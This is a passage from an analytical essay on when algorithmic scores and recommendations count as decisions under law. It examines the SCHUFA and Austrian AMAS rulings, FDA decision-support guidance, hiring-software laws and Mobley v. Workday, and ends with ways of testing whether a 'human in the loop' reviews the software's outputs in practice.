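The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA's scoring was already a decision under Article 22.

In ordinary terms, SCHUFA's argument was reasonable. A score of 85.96% is an assessment because it doesn't specify an action. The lender sets the rule that turns the score into a decision. A bank that requires 85% would have accepted OQ's score, while one that requires 90% would have rejected it.

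### How the court turned a probability into a decision

The CJEU read Article 22 as applying when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

On the first condition, the court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It relied on the preamble, which states that a decision "may include a measure", and on Article 22, which covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts that change their legal position.

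The second condition was easy to meet, because SCHUFA's software calculates the probability from personal data automatically.

On the third condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". Such a score therefore affects the applicant significantly, even if SCHUFA never deals with the application.

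The court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it scores a person and a third party "draws strongly" on the score to start, carry out or end a contract with that person.

Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on which act is treated as the decision. If it is the bank's refusal, an employee who considers the application may be enough to stop it from being solely automated. If it is the score, software has made the decision before the employee gets involved. The employee's actions then matter only because they affect how strongly the bank relies on the score. Genicot remarks that the court seems to have swapped the first and third conditions, since it considered whether the score settled the outcome under "effects" and not under "decision".

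It isn't obvious how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. In the English text, the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. A score that is one of three things a bank takes very seriously could fit the first description but not the second. The language of the case was German, and the German text uses *maßgeblich* in both places. The word means something like "decisive" or "authoritative", which suggests a higher standard than "draws strongly" does on its own.

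### The gap in protection

The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal could be a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty under Article 22, and OQ couldn't use the right of people subject to automated decisions to demand an explanation of SCHUFA's scoring logic. She might be able to demand one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court called this "a lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the final decision between them.

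This is a strong argument for making SCHUFA explain its scores. But an applicant also needs to know the bank's cut-off, which SCHUFA may not know. Even if OQ learned how SCHUFA arrived at 85.96%, she wouldn't know whether 87% would have been enough. The court did not decide whether the bank's own refusal also falls under Article 22.

Mike describes a Swedish case about this other half of the explanation. In March 2022, Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna, a bank that makes automated credit decisions. Klarna's privacy notice had listed the types of data it used, such as contact and financial information. The authority said Klarna also had to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal, which amounts to disclosing part of the mapping rule.

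Under the SCHUFA judgment, scoring that meets the three conditions is illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one German law, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, might authorize SCHUFA's scoring. Section 31 requires, for example, a scientifically recognized statistical method and forbids scores calculated only from addresses. But it regulates the *use* of a score, not its production, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, adding that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of Article 22.

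### One score, many customers

Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out that, awkwardly, it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. Suppose one bank rejects everyone who scores below 90%, while another considers the score along with the applicant's salary, savings and explanation of an old debt. SCHUFA makes a decision when it sends 85.96% to the first bank but not when it sends the same number to the second. It may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with, and either bank could change its practice without telling SCHUFA.

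An organization that makes automated decisions has to inform people before it processes their data, so a credit agency would need to know in advance how each customer will use a score. That is difficult because employers and insurance companies use credit scores too, perhaps in ways the agency never expected.

It would also be hard to prove how strongly a bank relies on a score. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 applicants have low scores and it turns down 196 of them. That is "almost all", but if 150 of those would have failed the bank's checks on income and debt anyway, the score changed the outcome for only 46. The refusal rate can therefore make a bank seem to rely on the score much more than it does. The CJEU didn't have to address this, because the Wiesbaden court assumed in its question that the lender relied strongly on the score.

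Genicot suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions, whatever happens to them afterwards. This rule would be much easier for an agency to follow. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. It requires agencies to disclose people's scores to them for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered the score. But the American rule is a duty to disclose, while Article 22 is a prohibition. If every score were a decision, an agency would need an exception even for scores that lenders barely look at. A duty to explain all scores would close the gap that worried the court without extending the prohibition to every score.

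### How the agency, lawmakers and courts responded

After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers consider its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. If that is true, many of its scores may fall outside Article 22, although the Wiesbaden court had found otherwise for bank loans. In February 2024 the German government proposed replacing section 31 with a new rule on scoring, but parliament had not passed it by the election a year later.

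The CJEU dealt with the trade secrets argument in February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. As Mike explains, it held that people must receive a concise and intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, even if the company claims its algorithm is secret. A court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest against the individual's. The company can't simply refuse, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, so a list of inputs or a page of equations is unlikely to be enough.

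Mike would extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to several automated steps that together affect someone's livelihood or access to services, even if no single step does. He thinks a lasting drop in someone's standing in a system is significant enough for Article 22, but missing out on one opportunity is not. If an app offers a delivery job to one courier instead of another, the second courier loses a single job. If it also marks that courier as unreliable and ranks them lower from then on, it affects every future job.

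This distinction is helpful when software ranks people without formally rejecting them, but the line may be hard to draw. A recruiter who never opens the lowest-ranked files does not change any applicant's lasting status, yet those applicants may have missed out on a job they badly wanted. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting as an example of a decision with significant effects.

### An Austrian "assistance system"

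SCHUFA and the bank are separate companies, but Austria's public employment service, the AMS, both calculated a score and employed the people who used it. It began developing the scoring tool in 2016 and called it the Labor Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), a name that described a supporting role.

AMAS estimated the probability that an unemployed person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care responsibilities and the local job market. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the litigation, the high group got help finding a job quickly, the medium group could receive every kind of support, and the low group could receive 90–95% of that support but not expensive specialist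 training.

The probability is an assessment, but the groups come close to recommendations, because each is linked to a different level of support. Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with the job seeker and make the final classification themselves. The AMS planned to make the tool compulsory on January 1, 2021.

Over the next five years, one authority and two courts ruled on whether it could:

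| Date | Who ruled | Result | View of Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned AMAS from January 2021 | Some advisers might rely on the tool alone |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban | Article 22 didn't apply, because advisers had the final say |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Sent the case back | The final say wasn't enough to rule out Article 22 |
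| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again | Article 22 didn't apply, because advisers played a substantive part |

The authority mainly objected that no law authorized this kind of profiling clearly enough. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but said that job seekers couldn't enforce those guidelines and that advisers might sometimes follow the score alone.

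The Federal Administrative Court disagreed because it took Article 22 to cover only decisions made without any human intervention, and the AMS guidelines required advisers to intervene. The authority had warned that shorter appointments might lead advisers to accept the score routinely. The court treated this as a question of whether the AMS enforced its rules, separate from whether the system was lawful, and so gave more weight to the tool's official role than to how people used it.

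### What the 2023 judgment held

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it. It agreed with the AMS that existing employment law was a clear enough basis for processing the data, including the health data. It treated Article 22 as a separate question and found that the lower court had applied the wrong test.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof pointed out that the lender had the final say in SCHUFA too. If AMAS was decisive in assigning a person to a group, AMAS itself could be the automated decision, even if an adviser formally confirmed the result. The lower court had found that training and guidelines kept advisers from accepting the output without question. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof said this might show that classifications weren't based *exclusively* on AMAS, but it didn't rule out that AMAS was *decisive*.

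The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that AMAS might be automated decision-making but did not decide whether it was, because the lower court had never established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight these carried. It sent the case back for a hearing. IOE's *Austria*, a summary from an employers' organization, wrongly reports that the judges "confirmed" that AMAS was automated decision-making.

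They also explained that if AMAS fell under Article 22, nothing in the statute of the employment service (AMS) authorized it. They left open whether another legal basis existed, but the AMS now had a strong reason to show that its advisers weren't just confirming the score.

### The facts that decided the last ruling

On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court found that they weren't. PPC Land reports the facts that it relied on:

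- An adviser always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their prospects.
- Training taught advisers to consider things that AMAS left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications.
- Advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" when their own assessment differed.
- AMAS could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Advisers could read an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible.
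- The AMS monitored how often advisers changed the result, so that it could step in if they accepted it routinely.
- Advisers had to record disagreements with job seekers and explain their reasoning, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

Several of these facts distinguish AMAS from SCHUFA. A bank usually can't explain why a credit agency gave someone a low score, but an AMS adviser could look up the reason. The adviser also had information that the tool lacked. For example, AMAS recorded education at only three levels, so an adviser could learn much more about a person's qualifications by asking. The duty to deviate is also unusual, because many organizations require staff only to justify disagreeing with a tool.

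There is much less evidence about what advisers actually did than about what they were allowed, trained or required to do. Polish clerks were also free to change their software's profiles but almost never did. PPC Land doesn't report how often Austrian advisers changed the result, although the AMS had started a pilot at the end of 2018 and monitored changes. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's suggestions. The court answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

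Advisers could have classified a sample of job seekers before and after seeing the AMAS output. This would have been a better test than an override rate, which wouldn't have settled the matter alone. If advisers chose the same group as AMAS for 70 people out of 100 beforehand and 95 afterwards, the tool would have changed about 25 classifications. A court could then have debated whether that level of deference, 25 in 100, was "decisive".

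It is probably too late to find out. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing most of its investment of about €2.5 million. AMS head Johannes Kopf said the ruling proved that the AMS had acted legally, but that it would not revive the tool. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting "continued use" of AMAS, although the AMS had already deleted the system. Eurofound adds that the court ruled out an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

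Other agencies can still use the ruling as a list of precautions. An agency that copies the guidelines but not the interviews and monitoring would have a much weaker case.

### Palmiotto's taxonomy

Both cases were about whether an output was decisive enough to count as a decision. Palmiotto's *When is a decision automated* instead classifies automated decision-making to analyze its effects on fundamental rights. Palmiotto argues that software can contribute to violations of those rights even when the process isn't fully automated.

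One of Palmiotto's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021. The software assessed families' risk but didn't make the final decision. As a result of its racially biased assessments, thousands of families fell into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children from their homes. An inquiry limited to whether the software had "decided" could have missed most of this harm.

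Palmiotto also mentions systems that identify asylum seekers without valid documents, allocate social benefits, detect tax fraud and give officials relevant information. These systems don't fit well into a single category of "automated decision". A system that allocates benefits may determine what a family receives, while a fraud detector may only determine whom an official investigates. The investigation can still do harm, for instance if it targets people because of their nationality. A lawyer could challenge such an investigation as discrimination without first proving that the software made a decision.

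This approach suits public agencies because many use software at several stages of one case. But a taxonomy doesn't create legal duties, so someone who wants human intervention or an explanation under Article 22 still has to show that there was an automated decision. SCHUFA remains the best authority for arguing that an earlier step counts as such a decision.

### Has reform changed Article 22?

Article 22 had not changed by late 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would have widened an exception without defining "decision", so the argument over whether a supplier's score counts as one would have continued.

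The proposal ran into opposition among the member states. The digital rights group EDRi reported in March 2026 that their first compromise draft appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22, and it welcomed this (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). By then, the privacy group noyb had analyzed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package for its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament.

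Until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, companies in the EU have to follow Article 22 as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA. The UK, which kept the article when it left the EU, has already rewritten its version.

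## Rules that apply or not depending on the tool's stated role

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a company a reason to say that its software doesn't decide anything. Other laws create a similar incentive by requiring testing, audits or notices only for tools that play a certain role. A vendor or employer may be able to avoid these requirements by giving a tool a smaller role, or just by describing its role as smaller.

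### How medicine classifies software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a scale for medical software with three roles. Software *treats or diagnoses* if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It *drives* clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking out patients with early signs of a disease. It *informs* clinical management if it offers options or background that won't lead to any immediate action. The scale combines the role with the seriousness of the patient's condition to give a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest):

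| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A tool for stroke patients therefore drops from category IV to category II if its developer can describe it as informing doctors instead of diagnosing the stroke. The line between driving and informing is hard to draw, since doctors often act on information. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022) reports that after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed rules on decision support in 2019, commenters wanted help telling "inform" from "drive". FDA's final version didn't use the scale.

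The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, classifies software by the work it does for the doctor. *Assistive* software detects relevant data without analyzing it. *Augmentative* software analyzes or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful result. A doctor has to interpret the output of both kinds. *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor involved at the time.

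Despite its name, the autonomous class covers recommendations as well as decisions. At its lowest level, the software recommends options that take effect only if a doctor acts on them. At its highest level, it decides to start managing the patient's care, and a doctor has to step in to stop it.

Vendors don't always want the label that gives their tool the smallest role. Software that reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic has its own billing code as an autonomous service. Much of its appeal is that no eye specialist has to interpret each image, and calling it assistive would weaken that appeal.

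### When decision support escapes FDA review

FDA generally regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which can mean that the developer needs permission to sell it. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions:

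- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA reads the third condition as excluding any "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". A list of treatments, even a ranked one, can qualify for the exemption, but a single treatment can't. Until 2026, FDA also treated the risk of a particular disease as a specific output. Software that ranked four heart drugs could therefore avoid review, while software that showed a 12% risk of heart disease could not, although only the first named an action.

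This gave developers a reason to add options. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics accused FDA of forcing developers to build "artificial choice" into tools when clinical guidelines favored one treatment. Little evidence suggests that the extra options would have protected patients. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors who saw several options did no better than those who saw a single recommendation.

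FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the old and new texts. FDA deleted the sentence about risk scores. It still says that software with a single specific output fails the third condition, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. FDA's own staff, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, pair tools that benefit from this policy with close variants that don't:

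| FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules | FDA still regulates | Why the variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | Too little time to review |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms and history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data | Analyzes a signal |
| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one type of care | Does this for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time to review |
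| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation, to guide immediate care | Too little time to review |

These variants all differ in more than wording. The FDA looks at what data the software analyzes and how quickly the doctor must act, because people in a hurry are more likely to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it. A developer can't avoid review of the 24-hour forecast by labeling it "for information only".

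The phrase "clinically appropriate" is much vaguer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA doesn't explain how a developer should judge when only one option is appropriate. FDA's examples suggest a generous reading. The back pain tool chooses between conservative treatment and referral to a surgical specialist, so at least two options are reasonable in general, even if only one suits a particular patient.

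The software in the left-hand column is still legally a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA could withdraw the policy if it saw a need. They think FDA used to be too strict about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA paper's two scales. The first runs from information that doesn't direct the user, to information that directs an action, to action under a doctor's supervision, to full autonomy. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the second scale, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency room ranks high, even though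 the software only provides information.

According to the paper, a disclaimer doesn't change a tool's role, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chatbot may start with general information and end up telling the patient what to do. The paper isn't policy, and FDA accepted comments on it until October 19.

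### Four definitions for hiring software

Laws on hiring software face the same question about role, but they answer it very differently. Four of them matter most here:

| Law | Wording that determines who has duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Output "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | City began enforcement in July 2023 |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology used to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | January 1, 2027 |
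| Colorado's 2026 law | Technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision | January 1, 2027, with possible delays |
| EU AI Act | Recruitment systems, except those that don't materially influence the outcome | Proposed delay to December 2, 2027 |

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

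New York City narrowed the phrase "substantially assist" when it wrote the detailed rules. The first meaning listed in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022) is relying "solely" on the output, with no other factors considered. The final rules also cover an employer that gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that the city's reading was narrower than the statute. That seems right, because a score that counts for a third of a hiring decision substantially assists that decision in any ordinary sense.

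California's definition also narrowed. In 2023 the state's privacy agency proposed covering any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. The next version covered systems that replaced human decisions or were a "key factor" in them. The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

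Under the test quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Where the regulations apply, people can opt out in some situations and find out how the technology was used to make a significant decision about them.

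Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* reports that the law's wide definition includes predictions, rankings, scores and recommendations that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. But the law imposes no duties for most of these tools, because its substantive obligations apply only when a tool materially influences a consequential decision.

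The start date is uncertain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says it depends on the state's attorney general finishing the required rules in time, and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law.

The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, but a recruitment system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing human assessment, or does a preparatory task. The provider, usually the vendor, decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exception.

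The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would leave vendors little room to use the exceptions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. A recruiter who checks every result doesn't change what the vendor built the system to do. The rules for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft refers instead to December 2, 2027, a date the Commission has proposed in a separate package of amendments.

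### One résumé-ranking tool under four laws

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads 200 résumés for one job, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 for predicted performance and lists them in order. Three companies use it:

- At Company A, a recruiter interviews the top ten applicants and never opens the other 190 files.
- At Company B, a trained recruiter reads every file, gives the score the same weight as experience and a work sample, and is free to ignore it.
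- Company C turns off the scores and uses the software only to sort résumés into folders by language.

Assume that each company is large enough for all of these laws and is hiring in the places where they apply.

| Law | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Probably covered | Probably no duties |
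| EU | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt only if the vendor offers a sorting-only version |

Company A has duties in New York, California and Colorado. It rejects 190 people based on the score alone, which New York's rules explicitly cover. A person decides to interview the top ten but doesn't look at any other information about the rest, so the company fails California's test of human involvement for those applicants. The score also clearly influences the outcome, which meets the condition for Colorado's law to apply.

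Company B gives the score a third of the weight. If it raised that to 40% and gave experience and the work sample 30% each, New York's rules would apply, because the score would outweigh each of the other criteria. The rules would not apply if the score and experience had 35% each and the work sample had 30%. Most recruiters don't use explicit weights, so an outsider would find it very hard to check whether the rules cover a company.

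California's rules exempt Company B for a different reason. Its recruiter understands the score, reads the whole file and can change the result. The test doesn't depend on how often the recruiter does so or whether the review does any good. A recruiter who met all three conditions but agreed with the software in 200 cases out of 200 would still count as involved.

Company B probably has duties in Colorado, because a score worth a third of the total is likely to change who gets some of the interviews. Under the law, losing an interview also seems to count as an "adverse outcome", which Skadden describes as a decision that materially reduces access to an opportunity or service, or leads to materially worse terms. No court has yet interpreted "materially influence", because the law isn't in force.

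In the EU, Companies A and B are using the same high-risk system, regardless of what their recruiters do. According to Enzai, which sells AI governance software, the Commission distinguishes tools that sort applications into predefined categories without evaluating them, which may be exempt, from tools that score or rank candidates. Under the AI Act, a listed system that profiles people also cannot be exempt, and predicting someone's performance at work is a standard example of profiling.

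Company C shows a drawback of this approach. It uses the software for a harmless task, but the classification depends mainly on the vendor's purpose, and the vendor sells the software for ranking people. A separate version that only sorts files could be exempt. However, the vendor couldn't qualify for the exemption by splitting the ranking into several minor steps. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system isn't exempt if it is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence the decision.

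### Who complied with New York's law

New York's law has been in force the longest, and there is some evidence of how employers responded to its definition. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have used hiring software, may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may have broken the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law applies to them and don't have to disclose their conclusion, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

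*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that the definition caused problems. They interviewed 16 people who worked on or studied the audits, and concluded that the law's unclear definitions had left vendors, employers and auditors to work out its scope themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants. Neither study measures how many employers kept a ranking tool but officially gave its scores less weight. The figures are consistent with many of these employers having exempted themselves, but they would look much the same if most had ignored the law.

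Weak enforcement makes that second explanation plausible, because an employer that doesn't expect to be checked has little need to find a favorable reading of the definition. In December 2025, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reported on 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. The city had found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones.

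### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law doesn't depend on how automated a hiring process is, but a vendor can still argue that only the employer makes decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from the vendor Workday. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every company rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone there had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

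Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers decided whom to hire. Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was an employment agency or, alternatively, the employers' agent, meaning that the employers had delegated part of their own role to it.

Before a hearing in May 2024, the judge sent both sides a list of questions. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the judge asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. If only employers could be liable, the vendor that had designed the discrimination would escape liability.

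In July 2024 the judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, nothing in the complaint showed it recruiting candidates. The judge accepted the second theory, finding it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote.

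Calling the output a recommendation doesn't help a vendor much under this reasoning, because recommending who should advance is part of the job the employer delegated. The CJEU had treated SCHUFA's scores similarly, looking at what the score did before anyone at the bank got involved. But the European judgment relied on a finding that low scores almost always led to refusals. The American judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Workday's software did.

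The case was still going in 2026. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the claim's central issue was whether Workday's system disadvantaged that group. An order of March 2026 attracted a lot of commentary, but the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up its effect as "not much, carry on" (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the court also allowed claims that the software might penalize disabled people indirectly, for example because of gaps in their employment.

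To win, the plaintiffs will need evidence, not just allegations, and some of it may be hard to get. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order the release of two important categories of evidence they had requested (CDF Labor Law, 2026). How employers used the output could also matter again at this stage, because the software can't have caused an employer's rejections if that employer read every application and ignored the software.

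### The case for tying duties to a tool's role

If these definitions encourage people to understate what their tools do, lawmakers could apply the same duties to every tool, but that would be expensive for software that hardly anyone worries about. The FDA's examples of exempt software include alerts about drug allergies and duplicate test orders, and reminders about cancer screening. Requiring a full review of each could keep useful software out of hospitals without making patients safer. A small employer that sorts résumés by language doesn't need a bias audit either.

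A threshold can also encourage better practice. California's rules reward a company for training its reviewers, giving them the whole file and letting them change the result. The National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) similarly advises developers to offer "options rather than commands" and make the software's reasoning clear to the clinician. A company that follows such advice has a reason to call its tool less decisive, because that description is probably accurate. A problem arises when a company can get the same benefit by changing only the description.

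Regulators can limit this by looking at a tool's intended use instead of its label. Under the AI Act, a vendor's advertising and sales materials help establish that use, as do its instructions. A vendor that promises customers an instant shortlist would struggle to persuade a regulator that its software only organizes files. The FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product.

Intended use is a less helpful test when what matters is how customers use the tool. A vendor can honestly tell recruiters to read every file, and some customers may still interview the ten highest-scoring candidates and reject everyone else. New York's definition depends on how employers use the tool, but an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to explain why. The AI Act requires a vendor that claims an exemption to document its reasons before selling the system and to show them to the authorities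 on request. If New York required the same of employers, an investigator could at least compare the weight an employer says it gives a score with the list of people it interviewed.

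## What "human in the loop" claims and how it is tested

California's hiring rules exempt a company whose reviewers understand the software's output and can change the result, so the exemption depends more on the reviewer than on the tool. Organizations often call such a reviewer a *human in the loop*, claiming that a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. Unlike "advisory", which describes an output, this term describes a whole process, including the staff, their workload and what happens to them if they disagree, so nobody can check the claim by looking at the screen.

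### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose a city's software looks for tenants who may be receiving housing benefit by mistake and recommends stopping their payments. A caseworker clicks "approve" or "reject" for each one, and the city assures tenants that there is a human in the loop. The city could be claiming any of four things:

1. A person is present: a caseworker sees each case before the payments stop.
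2. The person may override: the rules and the software allow the caseworker to click "reject".
3. The person is able to judge the case: the caseworker has the tenant's file, the training to understand it and the time to read it.
4. The person does change outcomes: some tenants keep their benefit because a caseworker looked at their case.

A caseworker may be free to click "reject" but see only a name and a recommendation. Another may have the whole file and an hour to read it, but approve everything because they fear their supervisor. The fourth claim can be true without the third, since a caseworker who rejects one in twenty recommendations at random changes outcomes without judging any of the cases.

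None of the claims implies that the person improves the decisions. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, even though they were present and free to override it.

### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate is easy to count but, as with Poland's employment clerks, a rate near zero could mean either that staff are rubber-stamping or that the tool is nearly always right. Suppose two cities use different software, and caseworkers in each reject 20 recommendations out of 1,000:

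| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 0 | 100 |

Both cities can truthfully report that their caseworkers overrode the software 20 times. In the first city, the caseworkers find every mistake. In the second, they correct 10 mistakes, miss 90 and add 10 of their own, which leaves as many wrong outcomes as no review would have.

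The override rate would mean more if the cities also knew how often their software was wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the two figures. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't really reviewing. That standard is sensible for a large caseload but too strict for a small one. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 cases contain no mistakes, so a careful caseworker would have nothing to reject. Over 500 cases, that chance is far below 1%.

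Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK data protection regulator's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. On this view, an organization with a very low override rate isn't necessarily breaking the law, but it needs other evidence that its reviewers are assessing the outputs.

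### Evidence that reviewers are reviewing

The most direct test is to plant mistakes. Each city could add 50 cases to the queue with recommendations it knows are wrong. If the planted mistakes are typical, caseworkers in the first city should reject nearly all of them, and caseworkers in the second about five. Each city should also count how many correct recommendations its caseworkers reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake.

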